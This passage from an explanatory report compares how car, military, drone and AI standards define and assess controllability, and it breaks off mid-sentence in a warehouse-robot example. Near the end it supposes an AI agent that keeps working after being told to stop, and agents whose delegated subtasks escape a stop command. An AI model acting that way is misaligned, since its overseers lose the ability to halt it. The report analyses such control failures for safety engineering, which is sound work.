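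They found neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 sufficient from automation level 3 up. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers will resolve every error they identify, which is impossible for a perception system. For example, if the system must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre, intensive testing will always turn up a case where it fails. ISO 21448 allows for such uncertainty and suggests breaking down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but it is vague about how to do so.

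An alternative is to build the car and drive it until there is enough evidence that it is safe. If the limit were one serious failure in 10 million hours, showing that the car meets it would take about 30 million hours without a serious failure. A fleet of a thousand cars would have to drive day and night for more than three years. A software update could then make much of that evidence obsolete. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap".

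Their solution is to estimate the risk from its parts. Engineers identify scenarios in which the car could cause harm and design redundant systems to cope with them. They measure how often each component fails, then simulate many encounters in which the failures, the traffic and the driver's behaviour vary. This gives an estimate of the remaining risk, which must be low enough for a *positive risk balance*, meaning the system causes less harm than human driving would. A sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainties affect the result most, and monitoring continues after the car goes on sale.

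An example with three sensors shows how much testing this can save. A camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 test encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. A sensor that has never failed in 1,000 trials may still fail in the next, so Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. Braking fails if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, which for independent sensors has the probability

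*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the complete car, engineers would need around 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many.

Most of that saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues state as an assumption of this first analysis. If something such as thick spray from a lorry stopped two sensors from working together in one encounter out of 10,000, the probability of failure would rise to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate. Yet 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. A quantitative framework is therefore only as reliable as the search for common causes of failure, which still depends on expert judgement.

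Even so, quantitative criteria can account for details that the controllability classes miss. If a driver takes over in four cases out of five, the calculation uses that probability directly instead of assigning a class with cutoffs at 90% and 99%. It also counts the milder injuries when a car halves its speed before a collision, which answers Ellims and Monkhouse's complaint that ISO 26262 has no concept of partial control. Werling and colleagues keep the older integrity levels for hardware faults and software bugs and use statistics for the rest. This looks like the strongest available approach for perception and decision-making from level 3 up, but it is also the most demanding. A small supplier of brake parts has neither the driving data nor the simulation to use it, and an outsider cannot easily check the result.

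### Takeover, override and stopping in UN rules

Regulators cannot wait for the standards to settle how to rate controllability when the driver is absent. The United Nations' vehicle regulations, which many countries apply when approving new models, mostly do not use such a rating and instead specify what the car must do when the driver is needed.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers level 2 systems. The driver remains responsible and must be able to override the system at any time. The regulation addresses Bainbridge's problem by requiring the system to monitor whether the driver is attending to the task, escalate its warnings if not, and stop the car if the driver still does not respond.

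UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, which a later amendment raised to 130 km/h. When a system reaches its limits, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which slows the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². Except after a severe failure, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre.

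Ten seconds matches the longer estimates of how long drivers take to return their attention to the road. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 160. The automation must therefore handle more than half a kilometre of motorway after it requests a takeover, so shutting down, the usual safe state in a conventional car, is no longer acceptable. The system needs enough redundancy to keep driving after many of its own faults. Stopping is also risky, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it.

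The driver can override a Regulation 157 system by steering, but only with an input above a threshold of force and duration, so that a knee against the wheel doesn't switch off the automation by accident. The driver can also override it by braking harder than the system does. If the driver's input would itself cause an imminent collision, the system may reduce or suppress it. The regulation therefore doesn't assume that the human is always the final safeguard. If a startled driver wrenches the wheel towards a lorry, the automation may control the hazard that the driver has created.

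On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted broader rules for automated driving systems, with identical requirements under two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They don't cover assisted driving, so level 2 remains under Regulation 171. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by a vehicle security company, explains that the rules distinguish between features that need a "fallback user" to resume control on request and features that don't. If a feature needs one, the system must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which is probably a more accurate term than "minimal risk" for a car stopped on a motorway.

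The requirement to check readiness matters most for the controllability rating. Regulation 157 already requires the system to monitor whether the driver is available, but a person can be awake, belted in and facing forward without understanding what they need to do. AUTOCRYPT says the new check is meant to prevent mode confusion. The TNO researchers found that no single measurement detects such confusion reliably.

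Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They will also have to keep monitoring the system's performance on the road. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the rules set no quantitative performance requirements. A manufacturer may use a numerical acceptance criterion like BMW's, but has to choose and defend the number itself. Two regulators could also judge the same safety case differently.

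The new rules are not yet in force. Under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals, they take the form of UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30, 2026, and it becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, and UN officials expect the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a separate 1998 agreement, under which the same text is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and each country has to bring it into national law by its own procedure. GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle regulation documents, already lists a proposal for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

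## Software authority in military systems and loss of control in drones

Car and aircraft analyses estimate whether a driver or crew could cope with a failure. Two other methods largely avoid that estimate. The US military grades software by how much authority it has over something dangerous, and drone regulators limit how often an operation may go out of control.

### Software control categories

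The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out a method for finding and reducing hazards in all kinds of military equipment. It defines risk as a combination of the severity and probability of a mishap. For hardware, engineers can often estimate the probability from the failure records of similar parts. Software is usually written for one application and has no such record, so the standard treats its failure probability as very hard to determine.

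Fault tree analysts face the same gap. In a 2018 presentation, Smith explained that they typically set the probability of a software failure to 1 unless some analysis supports a lower figure. If the software is bound to fail sooner or later, the risk depends on what else could prevent the harm. The standard therefore gives each software function a *software control category*, which reflects its autonomy, its authority over hardware and the redundancy around it:

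| Category | Name | Role of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls potentially hazardous hardware, with no possibility of detection and intervention in time to prevent a mishap |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another controller must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection against each hazardous condition |
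| 4 | Influential | Gives operators safety-related information, but they need not act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies safety-significant information |

Analysts then combine the category with the severity of the worst mishap. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps involve lesser injuries and losses. The result is a *software criticality index*:

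| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the *level of rigour*, or how deeply engineers must examine the software. At index 1, they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires no safety work.

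If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the programme manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the high risk. For indices 2, 3 and 4, the manager records the contribution as serious, medium and low respectively. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

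*Level of rigour* resembles the car industry's ASIL, but the index used to assign it leaves out exposure and controllability. MIL-STD-882E also leaves more of the detail to the contractor than the car standard, ISO 26262, does. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) observes that the military standard does little to define specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk, and describes how to apply ISO 26262 in a military setting.

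### A weapon release function

Suppose software controls the bomb rack on an unmanned aircraft. A bomb released over friendly troops could kill them, so the severity is catastrophic.

In the most autonomous design, the software chooses the moment and opens the rack immediately. Nobody can intervene, so the function is in category 1 and has index 1. A second design announces each release ten seconds in advance, and an operator can cancel it through a separate circuit that cuts power to the rack. This puts the function in category 2, but the index is still 1. In a third design, the software only proposes a release, and the operator must complete the command. Independent devices also block the rack outside the target area, and the operator can check the target against a second source of information. The function is then in category 3 and has index 2.

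The human veto therefore does not reduce the programme's work, and the third design removes only the analysis of the code. The designs would differ more if the worst outcome were critical rather than catastrophic, because they would then get indices 1, 2 and 3.

### The penalty for autonomy

The matrix requires more work on software with more autonomy, however well that software performs. Suppose the fully autonomous design would wrongly release a bomb once in a million missions, and the software in the third design would wrongly propose a release once in a thousand missions. If the operator and the blocking devices together stop nine out of ten of these proposed releases, the third design drops a bomb by mistake once in 10,000 missions. That is a hundred times as often as the fully autonomous design, yet the matrix requires less work on the third design.

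Nobody knows the software's error rate when development begins. A programme can justify a claim of one error in a million only by examining the software closely, which is what index 1 requires. Under the standard, a low index number means that the design needs more analysis and testing, not that it is unacceptable. An autonomous function that passes this analysis and testing warrants some trust, but an error in it would still take effect without anyone catching it first.

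This defence is weaker for protective software. A function that aborts a release when people enter the target area, or that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground, is useful because it acts faster than an operator. If it acts without any possibility of intervention and an error in it could be dangerous, it falls in category 1. A programme could avoid that category by leaving the task to a person who is too slow to do it well. The matrix would then favour the more dangerous design, because it counts the software's authority but not the human errors the software prevents.

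### Credit for a human check

The military standard's control categories depend on whether someone or something can intervene, not on how often the intervention would work. ISO 26262 attaches percentages to its controllability classes, but a programme using the military standard does not have to show that 90% of operators would cancel a mistaken release.

Some of the wording guards against a check that exists in name only. For category 3, it is not enough for the operator to press a button after reading the software's recommendation. Each hazardous condition must also have redundant, independent protection. If the operator's only information comes from the software, a software error can lead the operator to make the same mistake.

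Category 2 is worded less carefully. Its entry for displays covers information that requires immediate action, on the assumption that the time available "does not exceed" the time an adequate response requires. Read literally, this puts cases where the operator has just enough time, or too little, in the semi-autonomous category. The drafters probably meant the reverse. An analyst should estimate both times in any case, because an operator with four seconds to make a ten-second decision provides no more protection than having no operator.

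An appendix, which is guidance rather than a requirement, gives the most credit for a human check. It rates the risk of a software defect by the protection that would remain against a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if no independent interlock remains, serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain and low if three remain. The appendix gives a human action the same weight as an interlock, which is a device that physically or logically blocks a dangerous action.

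The appendix's medium rating can be generous, because it covers arrangements with very different failure rates. In a hypothetical case, two independent interlocks that each fail once in a thousand times would both fail once in a million. Two officers who each miss one wrong recommendation in ten would together miss one in a hundred if they judged independently, but still one in ten if the second officer trusted the first.

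This equal weight is also hard to reconcile with the standard's own ranking of safety measures. Engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then change the design, then add engineered safeguards, then provide warnings. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. A human action usually depends on a warning and on training, so it belongs near the bottom of the ranking.

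A better rule would be to credit a human check only after testing it. Testers could show operators occasional wrong recommendations during realistic missions, without saying when, and count how many the operators reject. If 29 operators all rejected an unexpected error, the formula used for driver tests would support a success rate of at least 90%. Even this result would justify far less credit than the appendix gives, because an interlock that failed one time in ten would hardly be worth installing.

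### Loss of control in Directive 3000.09

MIL-STD-882E covers military equipment in general. Weapons with autonomous functions are also subject to the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires software safety work under MIL-STD-882E and adds rules on human judgement, testing and approval. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

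The main hazard the directive addresses is an *unintended engagement*, such as an attack on the wrong target. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Operators need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These are all controllability requirements.

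The directive treats loss of control to an enemy separately. The 2012 edition referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 edition refers to unauthorised parties interfering with the system's operation, and requires safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures in proportion to the possible consequences. The newer wording is broader because it includes an enemy who feeds false positions to a drone's navigation without taking command of the drone. Neither wording describes a weapon that has stopped responding to anyone, so the rules on failures, unintended engagements and deactivation have to cover that case.

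The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but how much human control this demands is disputed. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. It also pointed out that the directive permits exports, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control of the weapons.

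US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they target only equipment, not people. These attacks leave the operator little time to act. If missiles arrive every few seconds, the operator can switch the weapon off but can hardly review each shot. The weapon would still count as supervised under the directive, but an analyst using MIL-STD-882E might have to put its firing software in control category 1 (autonomous).

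This exemption is reasonable because a delay could kill the people the weapon is defending, and because it targets objects. But having a supervisor is poor evidence that anyone could stop a mistaken shot.

### Revisions to the directive and the standard

US military leaders revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. Under MIL-STD-882E, such a change could move a function from category 3 to category 2, or to category 1 if the human cannot intervene in time. If the function could kill, the programme would then also have to analyse the code.

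In a statement reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon maintained that a human operator has always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09. The directive's text is looser than that, since it contains an approval process for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the 90-day deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed the risks sufficiently. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating hastily fielded weapons to cause it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons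 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 edition still appears to be current.

MIL-STD-882E dates from May 2012, and its only amendment, Change 1, appeared on September 27, 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the changes, which mainly add civilian harm to the standard's definitions and requirements and do not affect the software tables. The plan that prompted the amendment had called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. This would be a means of regaining control, but the changes Hales lists do not mention it by name.

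A larger revision, MIL-STD-882F, may follow. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that by October 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and expected to prepare the new edition if the department approved. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement dated May 1, still refers to MIL-STD-882E, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended version as the most current.

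### An operation out of control

The same civil drone may survey a farm or deliver parcels over a suburb, but a crash matters far more in the suburb. Certifying every such drone like an airliner would cost too much. The *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) therefore assesses the operation rather than the aircraft alone. It comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators.

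SORA analyses the hazard of an operation being out of control. This means that the outcome depends largely on luck, contingency procedures cannot handle the situation, or people are in grave and imminent danger of death. A milder state, called an abnormal situation, comes before it. According to a British glossary copied by Dronedesk, nobody on the ground or in the air is in immediate danger in an abnormal situation, but the crew must use contingency procedures to bring the operation back under control.

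The definition applies to the operation, not to the pilot's connection to the aircraft. If a drone loses its radio link and automatically flies home along a planned route, the pilot can no longer command it, but the operation is still in control because a contingency procedure is working. Under the ISO/IEC TS 8200 definition, the same drone could count as out of control during the flight home.

Counting such borderline cases changes the reported rate of loss of control. An operator who counts every lost link will report a much higher rate than one who counts only crashes and escapes. In consultation responses that EASA published, one commenter proposed a series of changes to keep the definition of loss of control consistent with other JARUS documents.

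### From ground and air risk to an assurance level

SORA first produces a *ground risk class*, which reflects how much harm an uncontrolled drone could do to people below. *SORA risk assessment*, a guide from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, describes this class as the risk of the drone striking a person. The class depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live or gather in the area. Operators can lower it with measures such as a parachute. They also determine an *air risk class*, which ranges from ARC-a, for airspace where other aircraft are very unlikely, to ARC-d, for the busiest airspace.

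The two classes together give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI:

| Final ground risk class | ARC-a | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

An operation with a ground risk class above 7 is too dangerous for the method and needs certification more like that of a crewed aircraft.

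Each SAIL level has a target for how rarely the operator may lose control. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* gives the probability as 10 to the power of minus the SAIL number per flight hour. That is less than once in 10 flight hours at SAIL I, once in 100 at SAIL II, and once in a million at SAIL VI. The lower levels are much less strict than crewed aviation, which has a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but a small drone that crashes while flying over empty fields will usually hurt nobody.

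### A survey drone over farmland

Under version 2.5 of SORA, a drone up to 3 metres across, with a top speed of up to 35 metres per second, has a ground risk class of 4 when surveying farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. A parachute of medium robustness, the middle of SORA's three grades, lowers the class to 3. If the drone stays low in uncontrolled airspace, away from towns and airports, its air risk class is ARC-b. Together, these two classes give SAIL II, which limits loss of control to less than once per 100 flight hours.

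If the same drone flies where up to 500 people live per square kilometre, the ground risk class rises by one and the operation needs SAIL III. The tolerable rate of loss of control drops to once in 1,000 hours. If the drone flies in low airspace over a city, the air risk becomes ARC-c and the operation needs at least SAIL IV, however effective the parachute is.

A rough calculation shows why each class corresponds to a factor of ten. Suppose the farmland has 20 people per square kilometre, and a crashing drone sweeps over 50 square metres. Each crash then hits 0.001 people on average. If the parachute prevents nine out of ten deaths, each loss of control causes 0.0001 deaths, and one loss in 100 hours means one death per million flight hours. That matches the target behind SORA's ground risk classes. With ten times as many people below, each crash would kill ten times as many, so the operator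 could lose control only a tenth as often and still meet the target.

### Containment

All of this assumes that the drone comes down in the area where the operator assessed the risk. If the farmland borders a town, a drone that keeps flying after the pilot loses control could crash among many more people. SORA therefore separately requires *containment*, which limits how likely the drone is to leave that area.

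*AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* breaks a drone's escape into four events. First, the operator loses control. Second, the drone does not crash inside the planned flight volume or the *ground risk buffer*, a strip of ground around that volume where the drone may safely fall. Third, the containment measures fail. Fourth, the drone flies beyond the buffer.

In the same example, suppose one loss of control in ten leaves the drone flying, and the containment measures fail one time in ten. Control is lost once in 100 hours, so a drone escapes once in 10,000 hours. A nearby town with 2,000 people per square kilometre is a hundred times as densely populated as the farmland. If every escaped drone came down in the town with its parachute working, each escape would cause an average of 0.01 deaths, or one death per million flight hours. This equals the risk that the whole farmland operation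 creates for the people directly below it. Without containment, the risk to the town would be ten times as high.

Under version 2.5, the required strength of containment depends on the drone, the SAIL and the number of people in the adjacent area. That area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For the survey drone, the distance is 6.3 kilometres. Operations at low SAILs tend to need stronger containment because their operators may lose control of the drone more often.

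The simplest strong measure is a *flight termination system*, a separate device that stops the motors and lets the drone fall. Because it has to work when everything else on the drone has failed, its independence is more important than its sophistication. Deliberately crashing the drone in a field is safer than letting it reach a town, so a crash can serve as the safe state. In its comments to EASA on such systems, the manufacturer Safran associated enhanced containment with SAIL II and a baseline of one loss of control per 100 flight hours.

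### Evidence and adoption

SORA requires a set of safety objectives for each SAIL, and operators do not normally prove these rates by flying. With the same statistics as for driver tests, 300 flight hours without a loss of control would support the SAIL II target with 95% confidence, but the SAIL VI target would take 3 million hours. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) explains that a SAIL maps the maximum rate of losing control to controls on the operation, organisation, personnel, design and production, and describes the underlying assumptions as credible and conservative.

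SORA's weak point is estimating how much better training, maintenance and design reduce losses of control. They surely make such losses rarer, but the size of the reduction is partly a judgement, as is an expert's rating of a steering fault as C1. SORA's advantage is that flights produce evidence for checking its assumptions. If a thousand SAIL II drones fly 100 hours each and lose control more than 1,000 times in total, regulators will know that the assumptions were wrong. This check works only if operators report losses of control honestly and define them in the same way.

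JARUS published version 2.0 of SORA in January 2019, and EASA adopted it that October. EASA (2023) described the draft of version 2.5 as fully compatible with version 2.0 except for containment, where the requirements became less strict. JARUS released the final version in May 2024, and EASA incorporated it into its guidance through the 2025 decision. Britain has its own edition, UK SORA, under which the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 722K* (2025) provides for a SAIL Mark certificate that lets an applicant count some requirements as already met.

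### Authority and frequency

MIL-STD-882E and SORA can lead to different assessments of the same drone. If the survey drone flies by itself and nobody could intervene in time, MIL-STD-882E puts its flight software in category 1. The software may qualify for category 3 if a pilot must confirm each manoeuvre and independent devices guard against errors. SORA gives both versions the same SAIL if they have the same size, speed, safeguards and flight area. By SORA's measure, an autonomous drone is better if it loses control less often than a human pilot would.

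SORA can ignore who is flying because the damage from a falling drone is fairly predictable from its size, its speed and the number of people below. The harm from an out-of-control weapon depends on what the weapon does next, which a map of population density doesn't show. A frequency target is also useful only if past flights are a guide to future ones. Radio failures and motor faults may recur at a steady rate, but an enemy who discovers how to take over a weapon can use the method on every copy on the same day.

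Grading weapons software by how much authority it has is a sensible way to decide how much evidence to require before trusting it. The grade does not show how often the finished system will fail or whether its operator would notice. For that, a military programme could borrow SORA's approach by setting a maximum rate of uncorrected errors and counting errors the operator misses towards that limit. The programme would then credit a nominal human check only as far as its test results justify.

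## Controllability as a required property of AI systems

Standards for AI systems treat controllability as a feature that engineers build in. The definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the standards group on trustworthy AI, reproduces it as a property that "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". Unlike the car rating, this definition doesn't refer to harm or probability. A chess program with a pause button has the property, and an analyst can check for it before identifying any hazards.

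In the same vocabulary, a system is "autonomous" only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A robotaxi that can only drive where its operator allows is therefore not autonomous. The opposite is *heteronomy*, operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) describes a draft amendment to the standard that adds terms for generative AI, but no other change.

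ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, develops the definition into a framework. The original proposal, in BSI's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, justified the work on the grounds that nobody can fully explain how a deep neural network reaches its results, so its behaviour may bring unpredicted hazards. If people cannot rule out bad behaviour beforehand, they need a way to intervene when it happens. This is sensible, but controllability can only partly replace explainability, because a controller who does not understand the system may not realise when to intervene.

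### Reporting a state and executing an instruction

Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it represents its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and executes the controller's instructions and changes state as a result. A state is a stage of operation, such as "driving" or "stopped", that shows in the system's internal parameters and observable characteristics. Control engineers call the first condition observability. Kalman treated it as separate from controllability, so a system can be controllable in his sense but not under TS 8200.

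Either condition can fail in several ways, as the example of a warehouse robot shows:

| Condition | What is insufficient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Part of the state is missing | The robot reports its position but not whether its brakes work |
| Reporting | The report is late or wrong | The screen shows a stationary robot that has started to move |
| Reporting | The controller cannot interpret the report | The robot sends an error code that the supervisor on duty does not know |
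| Execution | The instruction does not arrive | Steel shelves block the radio signal |
| Execution | No suitable instruction exists | The supervisor can cancel the next job but cannot stop the current one |
| Execution | The system accepts the instruction but does not carry it out | The software acknowledges a stop, but worn brakes do not hold |
| Execution | The system reaches the wrong state | The robot stops so sharply that its load falls off |

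Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that anyone can prevent harm. The conditions apply only to the machine, so a robot with perfect reports and brakes meets them even if nobody is watching the screen. They also don't guarantee that the system has a safe state to go to. For example, a drone over a crowd can carry out a command to stop its motors and still cause harm by falling on people.

### Controllers, control points and handovers

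TS 8200 defines a *controller* as an authorised human or another external agent, such as safety software. Since an AI system does not control itself under this definition, ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two systems, one that provides the AI and one that provides the control. In a real robot, both systems may run on the same computer, even though the control system is defined as external to the AI. A crash of that computer then disables both the navigation and the stop function.

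Who counts as authorised to control an AI system can depend on who administers the computer. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, notes that users can get around any settings except centrally managed policy settings, and can get around those too on a device they administer. An employer therefore cannot enforce its limits on a user's own machine if the user wants to bypass them.

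A *control point* is a part of the interface where a controller can apply control, such as a switch, a software function or a signal receiver. The warehouse robot might have an emergency stop button, a wireless stop command, an adjustable speed limit and a route planner. The *span of control* is the subset of control points that a controller can use for a given purpose. For an emergency stop, it consists of the button and the wireless command. Controllers can also use functions that nobody designed for control. Sending the robot to its charging station is a slow way to stop it, but it may work when the stop command fails.

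Operators can easily overestimate how far their control over a software agent extends. *Position* (2026), a paper on controllability as a requirement for AI safety, proposes that a stop should also prevent the system from continuing through other tools or by delegation. If an agent has passed half its task to a second agent, a control point that reaches only the first agent leaves that half running.

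Control can move from one controller to another. In *engagement*, a controller takes over a set of control points, possibly with a confirmation. In *disengagement*, a controller releases them. Together they make up a *control transfer*, which does not itself change what the system is doing. For example, a supervisor who takes over a moving robot from the fleet software still has to brake it. If the software releases the robot too early, nobody controls it for a moment, and if the software never releases it, the software may restart the robot just after the supervisor has stopped it.

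During a transfer of control, the robot may be unable to detect whether the supervisor has noticed the request to take over, and the supervisor may not know whether the robot is carrying a heavy load. A confirmation reduces this uncertainty, but it is weak evidence of readiness because a supervisor can press "confirm" without having looked.

The *cost of control* includes time, space, energy, materials and effects on the surroundings. An emergency stop might take a second and a metre of floor, block an aisle and break some dishes. TS 8200 warns that some side effects are irreversible, especially in manufacturing, where stopping a machine halfway through a cut may ruin the part. Software agents can also have irreversible effects. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, no local control can reverse a sent message, a published file or code pushed to a shared repository. The handbook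 therefore puts a gate in front of such actions instead of relying on monitoring, since a stop command is useless once the message has been sent.

### Safe, unsafe and out of control

TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and treats every other state as unsafe. The car industry's safe state only has to be free of unreasonable risk, so the AI definition appears stricter. For example, a robot that stops in an aisle delays some parcels, which is presumably unwanted, so the stopped robot would not be in a safe state under TS 8200.

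An example in the specification suggests the opposite. A system that evaluates credit applications wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay, and blocks the loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. The applicant would probably call the result unwanted. Whether a state is safe evidently depends on whose wishes count, which developers have to decide for each product.

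The example does establish that safety and correct operation are separate. A robot sitting in its parking bay with a dead motor has failed but is safe. A robot can also be unsafe while operating as specified, for example if it follows its route exactly while a worker kneels in the aisle.

Uncertain states count as unsafe. A controller who doesn't know whether a robot is moving cannot choose the right instruction. If unknown states counted as safe, a broken sensor would make the robot appear safer. Designers cannot remove all such uncertainty. According to TS 8200, a deep learning model can always have unidentified states, because nobody can determine all its possible outputs in advance.

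This rule causes unnecessary stops. If, hypothetically, a stop costs €5 in delays and a collision costs €1 million, stopping the robot is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 200,000. The rule gives less guidance when stopping is itself dangerous. If a ventilator's software reports nothing, the nurse should treat the situation as unsafe, but switching the machine off could kill the patient.

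The *out of control state* is an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". TS 8200 lists four possible causes and leaves the list open:

- Communication interruption, such as a radio link that fails behind the shelves.
- "System defection", which presumably means a defect, such as a broken brake.
- Resource limitation, such as a processor too busy to handle the stop command.
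- Security, such as an intruder who locks the supervisor out.

The definition covers only failures to execute instructions. If the robot obeys but does not report its state, its state is uncertain and it is therefore unsafe, but it is not out of control. The word "feasible" also excludes instructions that no such machine could follow. A robot moving at 2 metres per second would have to brake at 20 m/s² to stop within 10 centimetres. If it cannot brake that hard and hits someone, it is still not out of control under this definition, whereas a car safety analyst would count that person's inability to avoid the harm.

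The word "cannot" is harder to interpret. Suppose an AI agent is told to stop and is technically able to, but carries on because its training has led it to prioritize finishing the task. It is debatable whether this agent *cannot* execute the instruction, and none of the four listed causes clearly fits. *Position* covers the case with a separate property called authority, which requires higher-priority safety constraints to reliably override lower-priority user objectives and the agent's own plans. For a risk analysis, it seems best to include this case in the out of control state, because the controller is equally powerless whatever the reason.

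The definition can also be too broad if read literally. Many robots switch off their motors when they lose the radio link, and engineers normally regard that as the safe response. A switched-off robot cannot receive a wireless command, so it might count as out of control, like the drone that flies itself home after losing its link. If the robot has a physical reset switch, it does not count as out of control, because someone can still give it an instruction.

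### A robot that stops promptly but reports late

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it takes one second and one metre to stop after a stop command. Its status reports reach the supervisor's screen three seconds late. The robot accepts and executes instructions, so the execution condition holds. The delay seems harmless, since the screen only shows the robot as moving for three seconds after it has stopped.

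If the fleet software restarts the robot and it accelerates at 1 m/s², it travels four metres before the screen stops showing it as stationary. A supervisor relying on the screen could tell a worker that the aisle is clear and send them into the robot's path.

A late report also hides a failed stop. Suppose the brakes ignore the command, and the supervisor has a separate device that cuts the motor power and applies a second set of brakes, equally strong. The supervisor learns of the failure only when a "stopped" report should have arrived and has not. That is one second after the command plus the reporting delay *d*. With speed *v* and braking rate *b*, the robot travels

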